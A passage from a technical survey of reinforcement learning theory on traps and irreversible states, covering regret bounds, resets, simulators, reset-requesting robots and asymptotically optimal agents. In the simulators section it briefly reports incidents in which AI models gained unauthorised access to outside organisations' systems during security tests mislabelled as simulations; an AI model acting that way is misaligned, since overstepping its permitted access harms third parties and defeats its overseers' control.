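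The diameter can exaggerate the difficulty of a problem, since a state may be hard to reach and not worth reaching. The bias span instead measures how much the starting state affects reward. Even when the best long-run average reward is the same from every state, some starting states give a one-off advantage, and the size of that advantage is the state's bias. The bias span is the difference in bias between the best and worst states. In the two-state example, an agent that starts in the bad state waits 1/p steps on average and misses half a point on each, so the span is 1/(2p), half the diameter.

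In *REGAL*, Bartlett and Tewari (2012) prove that the span never exceeds the diameter when rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that it can be far smaller. A version of their example has a state that gives a reward of 0.9 per step, where one action leads with probability 0.01 to a second state that gives a reward of 1 per step. The second state is absorbing, though not a trap, so the diameter is infinite. The span is only 10, because an agent in the first state needs 100 steps on average to reach the second and receives 0.1 less reward on each.

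Their algorithm, REGAL, replaces the objective of UCRL2 with

(long-run average reward) − C × (bias span),

and chooses the plausible model that maximises this. The penalty counts against models in which a wonderful state exists but takes an enormous time to reach. Its regret is of order H S √(AT) up to logarithms, where H is the span of the real environment. Unfortunately the right value of C depends on how often the agent will visit each state during the coming episode, so nobody can run the algorithm in this form. A variant called REGAL.C instead discards every model whose span exceeds a limit, which the designer must supply. *Efficient Bias-Span-Constrained Exploration-Exploitation in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) relaxes its optimisation problem to obtain an algorithm, SCAL, that a computer can run, but SCAL needs the limit too.

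A third variant, REGAL.D, was supposed to need no such knowledge. It guesses the length of each episode and doubles the guess whenever the episode turns out to be longer. Fruit and colleagues found an error in the proof of its regret bound. In two terms, the proof replaces the actual length of a period with the guess, which is at least as large. This is valid in the positive term, but in the negative term it makes the total smaller, so the result is no longer an upper bound. They could not repair the proof, and they conjecture that penalising the span may not be enough to learn MDPs with an infinite diameter.

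Methods that draw a model at random from the agent's posterior have a related problem, because their published regret bounds depend on the largest span of any model the prior allows. Fruit and colleagues describe an example with two states, with rewards of 0 and 1, where the agent moves from either state to the other with probability θ at each step. The span is 1/(2θ). A continuous prior over all values of θ between 0 and 1 allows spans of any size, so the bound is infinite even though every model has a finite span.

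Bias span does not help with traps. In the two-state example, both the bias span and the diameter go to infinity as p goes to zero. Bartlett and Tewari therefore restrict their results to weakly communicating MDPs.

### Why unreachable states defeat UCRL2

An MDP can also have an infinite diameter because the designer's list of states includes some that never occur. Besides Breakout, Fruit and colleagues give the example of mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must get up a hill. Designers usually define its states as all combinations of position and velocity within fixed limits. But the car can never be moving right at the left edge of the track, because it would have had to pick up speed from beyond the edge.

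Such states are harmless if known in advance, but they make UCRL2 fail. An unvisited state has the maximum reward in the most favourable model, and no amount of data reduces the plausible probability of reaching it to exactly zero. Even a tiny probability keeps the model's long-run average reward at the maximum, because that average does not depend on how long the agent takes to reach the state. If the plausible chance is one in a million per step, the average is still one point per step. The agent therefore keeps trying policies that might reach the state, and its regret grows in proportion to T.

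Jaksch and colleagues knew of this weakness. They suggested giving probability zero to every transition that the agent has not yet observed and adding extra exploration between episodes, at the price of a large constant in the regret bound. TUCRL, the algorithm that Fruit and colleagues propose, applies a similar idea more selectively. It follows UCRL2 except in its treatment of transitions from visited to unvisited states. It rules out such a transition once the agent has tried the action more than about

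√(t / (SA))

times by step t without seeing it happen. With two states and two actions, the threshold is 500 tries at step one million and 5,000 at step 100 million.

Because the threshold rises with time, an action that the agent has stopped using eventually falls below it again. The algorithm then readmits the transition and the agent explores again, which keeps it from giving up on a state that is merely hard to reach. Fruit and colleagues prove that at the start of every episode after an initial period, either the agent has already visited every state it can reach, or at least one action remains below the threshold and can still lead to new states in the optimistic model. The repeated checks take relatively few steps. If the agent can reach S′ states, it spends at most 2(√(S′AT) + S′A) steps on actions below the threshold, which is about 4,000 steps in a million for two states and two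 actions.

The resulting regret bound is of order

D′ √(Γ S′ A T) + D′² S³ A,

up to logarithms. Here D′ is the diameter of the reachable part, and Γ is the largest number of next states that any action there can have. The unreachable states no longer affect the part that grows with T. They do affect the second part, which covers an initial period of linear regret, and for a problem with 500 states the factor S³ alone is 125 million.

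### The price of not knowing what is reachable

On a communicating MDP, UCRL2's expected regret grows only logarithmically in T, rather than as √T, once it has enough data to separate the best policy from the others. Fruit and colleagues prove that when some states may be unreachable, no algorithm can achieve logarithmic regret without first incurring linear regret for a number of steps exponential in the diameter.

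Their proof uses a state x with two actions. Action d gives half a point and stays in x. Action b gives nothing but leads with probability ε to a state y, where the agent can get one point per step. If ε is positive, the agent should repeat b until it reaches y, but if ε is zero, y is unreachable and each try of b forgoes the half point from d. Until the agent has seen y, its data are the same in both cases, so it cannot know when to stop trying b.

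Suppose ε = 0.001. The agent needs about 1,000 tries of b to have a 63 per cent chance of finding y. To achieve logarithmic regret when y is unreachable, it must limit its tries to some multiple of ln T, say 10 ln T. It then makes its thousandth try when ln T = 100, after about 10⁴³ steps, and until then it probably loses half a point per step. An agent limited to √T tries makes its thousandth after only a million steps. Fruit and colleagues therefore argue that √T regret is the better choice.

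In this result, the agent does badly if it gives up on an untried possibility too soon. Traps create the opposite problem, as in the two-state example with p = 0, where the agent does badly if it tries the possibility at all.

### Simulations

Fruit and colleagues tested TUCRL on the taxi problem, in which a taxi on a small grid must pick up a passenger and drive to a destination. The standard version has 500 states, of which 100 can never occur. Averaged over 20 runs, UCRL's regret grew linearly with time, while TUCRL's levelled off as the theory predicts. When they removed the 100 impossible states, UCRL did slightly better than TUCRL. SCAL, which was given a limit on the bias span in advance, also beat TUCRL in that version.

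A smaller test with three states, one of them unreachable, showed the effect of the repeated checks. TUCRL's regret stayed flat except for jumps whenever the algorithm readmitted the unreachable state, and the intervals between jumps grew longer over time. SCAL's regret appeared to grow only logarithmically. In a version where the third state was reachable with probability 0.005 but not worth visiting, TUCRL did better than UCRL because it was slower to try to reach that state.

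The experiments used confidence ranges shrunk to 1 per cent of their theoretical width for the taxi and 5 per cent for the three-state problem, so the formal guarantees do not cover these runs. The pattern of the results still agrees with the guarantees.

### What TUCRL's starting assumption excludes

Fruit and colleagues describe TUCRL as the first algorithm that explores efficiently in any finite MDP without prior knowledge. This description assumes that the agent can return to its starting state from every state it can reach. The taxi problem satisfies the assumption because its 100 impossible states cannot be reached from the starting state. Breakout and mountain car also satisfy it when a new game or trial follows the old one, and Fruit and colleagues point out that the same is true of every problem with such resets.

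The assumption excludes every trap that the agent could enter. In the two-state example with p = 0, an agent in the good state can reach the bad one and cannot return, so TUCRL's guarantee does not apply. The truncation rule would not protect the agent either, because it rules out transitions only for actions that the agent has tried many times, and a single try of b traps the agent. TUCRL would therefore take b for the same reason as UCRL2.

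The term "non-communicating" is thus not enough to show that an environment is dangerous, since it covers both unreachable states and traps. TUCRL keeps a taxi from wasting time on places it can never enter, but it does not stop a robot from getting permanently stuck.

### Average-reward theory in 2025 and 2026

Later research has greatly improved the guarantees, mostly under the same assumptions. The best possible regret is of order √(H S A T), where H is again the bias span. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* reports that in 2024 the algorithm PMEVI-DT achieved this in a form that computers can run and without advance knowledge of the span, but only for enormous values of T. For a span of 10, ten states and two actions, its guarantee reaches the optimal rate after roughly 10⁵⁶ steps. The paper's own algorithm, from 2026, needs about 200,000 steps, or 20,000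 if the designer supplies the span, ignoring constants and logarithms. The paper also proves that some penalty for not knowing the span is unavoidable. Its results on ordinary regret still require a weakly communicating MDP. It drops this condition only for a weaker kind of regret that compares the agent with the best policy from the agent's current state, as PAC ("probably approximately correct") bounds also do.

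An algorithm can have low total regret and still perform badly for long periods. Boone and Gaujal (2025), in *Logarithmic regret of exploration in average reward Markov decision processes*, measure the loss over the T steps after an agent drops a good policy to test a worse one. Under the doubling rule, this loss grows in proportion to T, because an episode that starts late must run for a long time before any count doubles. The result covers UCRL2, REGAL and SCAL, among others. Boone and Gaujal replace the rule with one that requires an ever smaller proportional increase in a count, and the loss then grows only logarithmically. They prove this for ergodic MDPs, and for communicating MDPs if the agent knows in advance which transitions are possible. Every MDP in the paper has a finite diameter, so the agent can always recover from testing a bad policy.

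Work on safety constraints relies on similar assumptions. In *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, Yu, Baek and Lee (2026) study agents that must keep the long-run average of a second quantity, such as a safety score, above a required level. Both the regret and the total constraint violation grow as T^(2/3) up to logarithms, which improves on the earlier T^(3/4). The total violation is a running sum, so steps with a score above the required level offset steps below it. This offsetting makes sense for pollution or wear, but not for a catastrophe that later good behaviour can't undo. Yu and colleagues leave open whether their central theorem extends to multichain MDPs.

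*Regret Analysis of Average-Reward Unichain MDPs via an Actor-Critic Approach* (2025) makes an even stronger assumption, the "unichain" condition, which requires that under every policy the agent end up in a single set of states that it keeps revisiting. *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (2026) explains that every ergodic MDP is unichain, every unichain MDP is weakly communicating, and multichain MDPs include them all. Of these classes, only the multichain class allows traps.

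Some researchers work on multichain MDPs directly. *Faster Fixed-Point Methods for Multichain MDPs* (2025) speeds up value iteration, a standard method for computing good policies. With a complete model, traps are only a computational difficulty, because the computer can work out the consequences of an action without taking it.

Yu and Heidt come closer to the learning problem. Their algorithms need no transition probabilities or rewards in advance, but the designer must supply the transition graph, which shows the states that each action can lead to. The algorithms use the graph to divide the environment into regions within which the agent can always get back to where it was, and they learn the best behaviour inside each region by trial and error. They then compare the regions and decide which to stay in and which to leave. Yu and Heidt prove that the resulting policies reach the best long-run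 average reward from every state after a finite time, but they give no bound on the reward lost along the way.

The graph shows which actions are irreversible, but not whether they are harmful. Worlds A and B have the same graph, so an agent with one life would still have to guess. Yu and Heidt avoid the difficulty by allowing data from a simulator or several agents, and they note that a single run may not cover every relevant part of a multichain environment. They also suggest that an algorithm could learn the graph by exploring, but in a real environment with traps, that exploration would carry the risk that the graph was meant to reveal. Plaut and colleagues obtain sublinear regret for a single run in multichain MDPs, but their agent can ask a mentor for help.

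## Learning in episodes: resets and simulators as a safety assumption

UCRL2 and TUCRL learn in one unbroken run, so their guarantees require an environment in which the agent can find its own way back. Much of reinforcement learning theory instead divides learning into episodes of H steps, after which the environment returns to a starting state, whatever the agent has done. (In UCRL2, an episode is only a period with a fixed policy and involves no reset.) A chess program starts a new game after a defeat, and a simulated robot that has fallen over is upright again at the next trial. With resets, a trap lasts only until the end of the episode, so an algorithm can have sublinear regret even in an environment with many traps.

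### Regret and algorithms for episodes

Suppose the agent plays K episodes, or T = KH steps in total. Let V*(s) be the highest expected reward obtainable in one episode that starts in state s, and let Vₖ(s) be the expected reward of the policy that the agent follows in episode k. If episode k starts in state sₖ, the regret is the sum over all K episodes of

V*(sₖ) − Vₖ(sₖ).

With rewards between 0 and 1, no episode can add more than H to this sum. Errors in one episode affect the next only through what the agent has learned from them.

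Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, analysed an algorithm in which the agent starts with a prior probability for each possible environment and updates these probabilities with everything it observes. Before each episode, the agent draws one environment at random from the updated probabilities (the posterior), computes the best policy for that environment and follows it until the reset.

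The proof uses the fact that, given the data so far, the true environment and the sampled one have the same probability distribution. The best achievable reward is therefore the same in both on average. Expected regret then reduces to the expected difference between the chosen policy's reward in the sampled environment and its reward in the real one, which shrinks as data accumulate. The bound, averaged over the prior, is of order H S √(AT) up to logarithmic factors.

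*Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) presents UCBVI, an algorithm that uses optimism. Working backwards from the last step of the episode, it values each action by adding the immediate reward, the average value of the next states observed so far, and a bonus that shrinks roughly as 1/√N after N tries. An action the agent has never tried gets the value H, the largest total reward possible in an episode. Regret over T steps is of order √(HSAT) up to logarithms, provided that SA is at least H and T is at least about H³S³A. With ten states (S), two actions (A) and episodes of 20 steps (H), T must be at least about 16 million. *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025) tightened the bonuses, which roughly halved the regret in a simulation of a swimmer crossing a river against the current.

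The current form of the bound also covers environments whose transition probabilities differ from one step of the episode to the next. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the best possible regret is of order

min{√(H³SAK), HK}

for every number of episodes, up to logarithms. Zamir, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Log Gap*, removed the logarithms for large K, so the upper and lower bounds now differ only by a constant factor. Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, showed that posterior sampling in its original form also achieves √(H³SAK) up to logarithms, averaged over any prior. If the probabilities are the same at every step, H² replaces H³, which gives the √(HSAT) of UCBVI.

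None of these bounds contains the diameter. In the analysis of UCRL2, the diameter limited how much worse one state could be than another. Here that difference cannot exceed H, because the episode ends after H steps.

### What a trap costs with and without resets

In the earlier two-state example, action a earns half a point per step and action b leads to a state with no reward or exit. Over 100,000 steps, the best policy earns 50,000 points. The table shows how many points an agent loses if it takes b at the start of an episode, for different intervals between resets. The last column assumes an agent that must see b fail 100 times before it stops choosing b.

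| Steps between resets (H) | Episodes (K) | Loss from one entry | Loss if the agent needs 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 5 | 500 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 500 | 50,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| 100,000 (no resets) | 1 | 50,000 | 50,000 |

Entering a trap once loses the agent at most H points, so K episodes amount to K lives. If the agent has many more lives than its experiments need, it loses only a small share of its points to learning. Without resets it has one life, and the same exploration loses it all the points it could still earn. In Worlds A and B, a coin toss with resets loses half of one episode's points instead of half of all the points.

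Dividing the regret bound by H gives the number of completely wasted episodes it permits, which is of order √(HSAK). With ten states, two actions and episodes of 100 steps, this is about 20,000 out of 200,000 episodes, ignoring constants. For the first 2,000 or so episodes, the smaller term in the bound is HK, so the agent may waste all of them. The permitted number of wasted episodes keeps rising with K, even though their share of all episodes falls towards zero.

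Kosoy points out that random exploration eventually leads into every trap. The same is true of any algorithm designed for sublinear regret on a sufficiently general class of environments. Such a class contains both the environment where b is a trap and another where b leads to a full point per step. An agent that never tries b loses about half a point per step in the second, in every episode, so its regret is linear. To meet the guarantee, it must therefore try b, and it cannot avoid doing so in the environment where b is a trap.

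### Regret that forgives earlier errors

Some papers call a problem episodic even though nothing resets the environment. Kosoy points out that these papers divide the agent's life into blocks and compare the agent in each block with a policy that copies the agent's actions in all earlier blocks and acts optimally only in the current one. Suppose the agent in the two-state example takes b at the first step and never gets out. With blocks of 100 steps, it loses 50 points in the first block. Its regret in each of the remaining 999 blocks is zero, because no policy could earn anything from the state it is in. Its total regret is 50 by this definition and 50,000 by the ordinary one.

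This definition is reasonable when errors do not last, or when the question is how well an agent handles a situation it did not cause, as when a pilot takes over a damaged aircraft. Osband and Van Roy suggest that a designer could treat setting a power plant's production levels as a problem with one-day episodes. That works as long as yesterday's decisions have little effect on today's options. If the agent wrecks a turbine, the plant starts the next day without it, and a measure that takes each morning's state as given leaves out most of the damage.

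### Simulators

A simulator offers more than a reset. In the idealised version Zhang and colleagues describe, the learner can sample any action in any state without first reaching that state. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that simulators are everywhere in practice, but almost all research on algorithm design ignores the extra information they provide.

In the worst case, finding a policy within ε points of the best takes on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes, and Zhang and colleagues note that even an ideal simulator cannot improve on this order. With ten states, two actions, episodes of 100 steps and ε = 5, the formula gives 800,000 episodes. A physical robot that needs a minute for each would take about 18 months, whereas a computer can simulate them quickly and without its errors harming anyone.

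Training in a simulator is a valid way to deal with traps if the simulator reproduces every irreversible effect the agent could cause in the real world. Other inaccuracies matter less because the agent can correct them after deployment, but it discovers a missing trap only by entering it. Kosoy gives spacecraft and surgery as examples where a simulation may not capture every detail of the physical world.

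Even simple tasks can differ a good deal between simulation and the real world. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) had three AI coding agents develop programs that make a robot push a T-shaped block into a target position. All three succeeded in simulation, but two failed on the real robot, where friction and the block's movement varied between trials.

A supposed simulation can also turn out to be connected to the real world. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The test instructions had wrongly described the environment as a simulation without internet access. Restarting such a test does not undo its effects outside the test environment.

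### Physical resets

With a real robot, a person or a machine has to restore the starting state. The episodic guarantee holds if the reset restores everything that affects later episodes, and the regret fairly measures the harm if it includes everything that people care about. Damaged hardware violates the first condition, since a worn gear changes the transition probabilities and a broken arm may end the experiment with most of its K episodes unused. Harm to third parties violates the second. If a delivery robot injures a pedestrian, its owner can return the robot to the depot, but the pedestrian is still injured. A designer could include the injury in the reward, but with a penalty of a million points, a single episode can lose that many, and the bound grows accordingly.

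Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, measured how much time a robot loses to failures during physical practice, even when nothing breaks. Their low-cost robot arm has one learned policy that moves a cube from a table into a tray and another that moves it back, so each task resets the other. In a ten-minute trial with 11 attempts, failures took up 242 of the 434 seconds of movement. The experiment also showed how much a policy can depend on its starting state. The placing policy succeeded when run alone but failed all five times in the continuous loop, where each attempt began wherever the arm had last stopped. Returning the arm to a fixed position between attempts solved the problem.

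### Robots that ask for a reset

Resets take up people's time, so researchers have tried to reduce the number needed. An early method, Leave No Trace, trained a second policy to return the robot to its starting state and requested a manual reset when that policy failed. Most later work assumed that the robot could undo whatever it did. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) dropped this assumption and introduced PAINT, a method that tries to recognise irreversible states and requests a reset only in those.

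PAINT trains a classifier to estimate whether the agent can still get back from its current state. When the estimate falls below 0.5, the agent asks for help. A person then resets the environment and labels the states visited since the last reset as reversible or irreversible. The person can find the first irreversible state by binary search, which takes about 15 labels for 25,000 steps. The agent learns to avoid irreversible states because they give the low constant reward described earlier.

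The experiments used four simulated tasks, with five runs of each:

| Task | Irreversible event | Resets requested | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | falling into a trench | fixed schedule, every 500 steps | 3,260 |
| Moving a mug on a table | dropping it outside a boundary | 80 | 1,021 |
| Inserting a peg | dropping it off the table | 124 | 2,083 |
| Running at a set speed | flipping onto its back | about 750 | 8,748 |

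On the mug and peg tasks, the agent needed roughly one reset per 25,000 steps, up to 15 times fewer resets than earlier methods needed. A competing method that could not request extra resets used ten resets but made no meaningful progress. In the maze, safe-learning methods that require a label at every step needed 200,000 labels.

These results show that an agent can make good use of a limited number of resets, but it still needs them because PAINT learns which states are irreversible by entering them. In the maze, it learned more efficiently when the agent moved at random after it classified its state as irreversible. That is sensible in a simulated trench but unacceptable in a real accident. The classifier also marked large reversible parts of the maze as irreversible, which did no harm because the route to the goal didn't pass through them.

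The formal guarantee is weak too. If the classifier's estimate is wrong by at most δ in any state, the loss in discounted reward is at most about 2δ/(1 − γ)² times the range of the rewards. At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, this bound is 200 times the range, but no policy can lose more than about 100 times the range. *When to Ask for Help* left tests on real robots to future work.

Theorists have since bounded the number of resets as well. *Provable Reset-free Reinforcement Learning by No-Regret Reduction* (2023) gives an algorithm for environments with a suitable linear structure. Its regret and number of resets both grow as √K, up to logarithms, where K is the number of episodes. Running a hundred times as many episodes therefore takes about ten times as many resets, so the number the agent needs still grows without limit.

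Work in 2025 and 2026 has moved towards real robots and automatic resets. In *ENPIRE*, coding agents write the reset procedures, with human feedback during a one-time set-up. Hard limits on the robot's movements end an attempt before it goes too far, and the robot then resets the scene. Xiao and colleagues report success rates of 99 per cent on several delicate tasks when the robot is allowed up to eight tries. Much of the protection comes from the limits, which are a form of prior knowledge about where the danger lies. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a survey, similarly notes that a robot that needs few manual resets may still depend on a prepared workspace, a backup controller or expert corrections, and says researchers should report these along with the results.

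Telrandhe and Sharma tested two rules for when their robot should ask for help. Under the first, it asked only when the cube was out of reach, while under the second it also asked after two failures in a row. Over 51 minutes, the robot succeeded on 79 per cent of attempts under the first rule and 66 per cent under the second, and it asked for help twice as often per success under the second. The test had only five sessions, and the policies did not learn during it. But the records suggest that the extra requests were of little use because most failures were not traps, since the next attempt after a failed placement succeeded in 8 of 13 cases. A count of failures is thus a poor signal for requesting a reset, and a robot needs some way to tell a missed grasp from a cube that it can no longer reach.

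Other systems give this judgement to an AI agent. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) uses vision-language models to run the practice loop without scheduled resets and favours tasks at which the robot has recently failed. *UniIntervene* (2026) has an agent step in during training and use a memory of past interventions to guide the robot's recovery. Recovery may be less reliable for failures that the memory does not cover, including any trap the robot enters for the first time.

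## Guarantees measured from wherever the agent ends up: R-max and Thompson sampling

Many guarantees for runs without resets avoid the problem of traps by comparing the agent only with the best policy from its current position, so earlier losses don't count. PAC guarantees limit the number of steps at which the agent does badly by this standard. Asymptotic optimality requires only that the agent's behaviour approach the optimum in the long run.

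### Counting the bad steps

Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, use a measure that Kakade proposed in 2003. The sample complexity of exploration is the number of time steps t at which

V^π(sₜ) < V*(sₜ) − ε.

Here V*(sₜ) is the highest expected discounted reward obtainable from the current state, and V^π(sₜ) is what the agent will get from there on average, including any losses from future exploration. The designer chooses the tolerance ε. An algorithm is PAC-MDP if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of bad steps stays below some polynomial in S, A, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ). The definition does not restrict when the bad steps occur or how bad they are.

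In the two-state example with p = 0, where b leads into the trap, V* at γ = 0.99 is 50 in the good state and 0 in the bad one. With ε = 1, an agent that takes b at the first step has only one bad step, because no policy can do better once it is in the trap. An agent whose policy is to take a 1,000 times and then b enters the trap later but scores worse, with 390 bad steps, because the approaching loss lowers the value of its policy before it takes b.

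### E³ and R-max

Earlier researchers had proved a polynomial guarantee for agents with a reset button. In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, Kearns and Singh (2002) proved one that doesn't require a reset button. Their algorithm, E³ ("Explicit Explore or Exploit"), treats a state as known once the agent has tried every action there often enough to estimate each action's effects accurately. In any other state, the agent takes the action it has tried least there. In a known state, it computes two policies for the next T steps. One maximizes reward within the known states, and the other maximizes the chance of leaving them.

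At least one of these policies is always useful. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that no policy confined to known states comes within 0.05 of the best achievable average over T steps. The best policy must then get at least 0.05 of its average from paths that leave the known states. No path can average more than 1, so the best policy must leave the known states with a probability of at least 5 per cent. The agent can therefore either earn close to the best achievable average or reach an unknown state fairly quickly, and it can reach unknown states only a limited number of times before every state is known.

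In the two-state example, E³ enters the trap by the second step. If the agent takes action a first, it returns to the good state, where b is now the least-tried action, so it takes b next. For discounted reward, the algorithm halts when it has a nearly optimal policy for its current state, and every policy is optimal in the bad state. When the designer cannot supply the best achievable reward in advance, Kearns and Singh's simplest solution is to explore every state the agent can reach in reasonable time before exploiting.

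Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, replaced the two computations with one. The agent assumes that every insufficiently tried action leads to an imaginary state that gives the maximum reward forever, and it follows the best policy for this optimistic model. This policy either earns nearly the maximum or leads to something the agent does not know. In the discounted version that Strehl and colleagues analyse, the agent values an action at 1/(1 − γ) until it has tried that action m times, then estimates its value from the data. At γ = 0.99, the agent therefore values an untried b at 100 points and a, once known, at 99.5 at most, so R-max, like UCRL2, makes the agent take b.

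### Which guarantees hold in any finite MDP

Some of these results depend on a policy's mixing time, the number of steps before its average reward gets close to its long-run average.

| Guarantee | Condition on the MDP | What it means if there are traps |
|---|---|---|
| E³, average reward (Kearns and Singh) | Unichain, with an extension to any finite MDP; time depends on the mixing time | Competes only with a policy's long-run average from its worst starting state |
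| E³, discounted reward (Kearns and Singh) | Any finite MDP | The final policy is nearly optimal from the state where the agent halts |
| R-max, average reward (Brafman and Tennenholtz) | Any finite MDP; time depends on the mixing time | Competes only with a policy's long-run average from its worst starting state |
| R-max, discounted reward (Strehl and colleagues) | Any finite MDP; no mixing time or diameter | Nearly optimal from the current state at all but a limited number of steps |

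The average-reward guarantees are measured from the worst starting state, so they are empty when there is an inescapable state with zero reward, because every policy averages zero from there. Brafman and Tennenholtz defend this choice with an example in which any wrong action leads to a state of very low value. An agent without prior knowledge cannot tell which action is right unless it can return often enough to compare them. Brafman and Tennenholtz consider their results mainly of interest for games and MDPs in which every state is reachable from every other.

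The discounted guarantee for R-max needs no such condition. At any step, the agent either is nearly optimal from its current state or has a probability of at least about ε(1 − γ)/2 of soon trying an action it does not yet know. It can try such actions only about SAm times before it knows everything within reach. Once the agent is in a trap, untried actions outside it do not matter, because they cannot change what the agent can earn from inside.

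The bound on bad steps is S²A/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶), ignoring constants and logarithms. For the two-state example with ε = 1 and γ = 0.99, this is eight trillion steps. *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (2012) proves upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, the improved upper bound is of order N/(ε²(1 − γ)³), where N is the number of possible transitions. In the example, this lowers the bound to four million steps, but the agent still ends up in the trap.

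### Regret along the agent's own path

Researchers also use a form of regret that starts from the agent's current state. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs* (2020) defines it as the sum over T steps of

V*(sₜ) − V^π(sₜ).

*Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture Markov Decision Processes* (2020) credits this notion to Liu and Su, who proved bounds for it in *Regret Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (2020). The best possible regret rate is about √(SAT)/(1 − γ)^1.5, which does not depend on the diameter. In the two-state example, an agent that takes b at the first step has a regret of 50 points at that step and none afterwards, much as when regret is measured in blocks.

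He and colleagues remark in the first of these papers that an agent may enter bad states in its first few steps and get stuck there because nothing restarts it. They call this a fundamental limitation of online learning in discounted MDPs. *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation* (2026) still describes the definition as standard, and multiplies the loss by 1 − γ to express it per step. On that scale, an agent that gives up all future reward at the first step loses half a point in total. A stricter variant, in *Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Short Burn-In Time* (2023), evaluates each learned policy as if the agent would never improve it, but also starts from the current state.

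### Three kinds of asymptotic optimality

Outside finite MDPs, the next observation may depend on the whole history, and the agent may never see the same situation twice. Researchers then usually settle for guarantees without a time limit. Let dₜ be the difference between the best discounted value obtainable after the agent's first t − 1 steps and the value of its own policy from there, on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent is asymptotically optimal for a class of environments if dₜ vanishes in every one of them, in one of three senses:

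- strongly, if dₜ → 0 with probability 1
- weakly, if the average (d₁ + … + dₙ)/n → 0 with probability 1
- in mean, if the expected value of dₜ → 0.

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) introduced the strong and weak versions. Suppose one slot machine always pays 1 and another always pays 0. An agent that plays the bad machine only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on makes 20 bad pulls in the first million steps. It is weakly optimal, but not strongly optimal or optimal in mean, because dₜ is at least 1 − γ at each of those steps.

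Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in all computable deterministic environments. In one environment, "up" always gives a reward of one half and "down" gives nothing. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down", such as 29 in a row at γ = 0.99, because it loses about a quarter of its remaining value each time. A second environment is identical until the agent has stopped, but after that, 29 consecutive "downs" unlock a reward of 1 for every further "down". The agent never discovers this, so its value stays at least about 0.25 below the optimum forever.

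Weak asymptotic optimality allows the agent to keep checking, provided that the checks become rare enough. Randomised policies can achieve strong asymptotic optimality. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) constructs an agent that does so for discount functions with a bounded horizon. The agent explores with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn.

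An agent in hell counts as optimal under all three definitions. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this and say it seems unavoidable when learning in non-ergodic environments, including for PAC algorithms.

### Thompson sampling in general environments

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that needs only a finite or countably infinite list of possible environments, which must include the true one, and a prior probability for each. In each round, the agent draws an environment from its posterior and follows the best policy for it, as in the episodic method of Osband and colleagues. Here the environment never resets, so a round lasts for one effective horizon instead of one episode. The effective horizon is the smallest number of steps that contains all but a share ε of the remaining discount weight. At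 γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, it is 459 steps. ε shrinks towards zero over time, so the rounds get longer.

Leike and colleagues proved that the agent is asymptotically optimal in mean in every environment on the list. The posterior probability of the true environment never goes to zero. Any other environment that keeps some probability must continue to predict the agent's observations correctly, or the data would rule it out. The agent has at least some fixed chance of drawing each remaining environment and following its best policy, so in the long run these environments must make the same predictions about what would happen under each other's best policies.

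Now let μ be the true environment, ρ the one the agent has drawn, and V_ρ(π_μ) the value in ρ of the policy that is best for μ. Then

V_μ(π_μ) ≈ V_ρ(π_μ) ≤ V_ρ(π_ρ) ≈ V_μ(π_ρ).

The approximate equalities hold because the two environments behave nearly the same under both policies, and the inequality holds because π_ρ is the best policy for ρ. So the agent's policy π_ρ is nearly as good in the real environment as the best policy. All these values are calculated from the agent's actual history, so if the agent is in a trap, the comparison is between policies starting inside the trap.

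The result does not extend to strong optimality. Leike and colleagues give an example in which a better route may open at any time, so the agent forever keeps making checks that reduce its reward. They left open whether Thompson sampling is weakly optimal, but *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) lists it as such.

### Thompson sampling and traps

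Worlds A and B each have a prior of one half, so the agent draws the wrong world half the time and goes to hell. Its first reward identifies the world, and dₜ is zero from the second step on in both heaven and hell. The agent is asymptotically optimal after one step, but its expected regret is T/2, the lowest any algorithm can achieve here.

Thompson sampling does much worse than necessary when a safe alternative exists. Suppose that action a gives half a point per step, and the agent believes that action b has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a full point per step for ever and otherwise leads to a permanent zero. The expected reward from b is only 0.01 points per step. But repeating a provides no evidence about b, so in each round the agent still has a 1 per cent chance of drawing the favourable environment and taking b. After 100 rounds, or about 46,000 steps if each round lasts 459, the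 probability that it has taken b is 63 per cent, and it is certain to do so eventually.

Any asymptotically optimal agent has this problem, for the same reason that algorithms with sublinear regret in episodes do. Leike and colleagues write that such an agent has to explore all the traps because they might contain hidden treasure. Cohen and colleagues later proved that, under an assumption about the environment, an asymptotically optimal agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

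### When asymptotic optimality implies low regret

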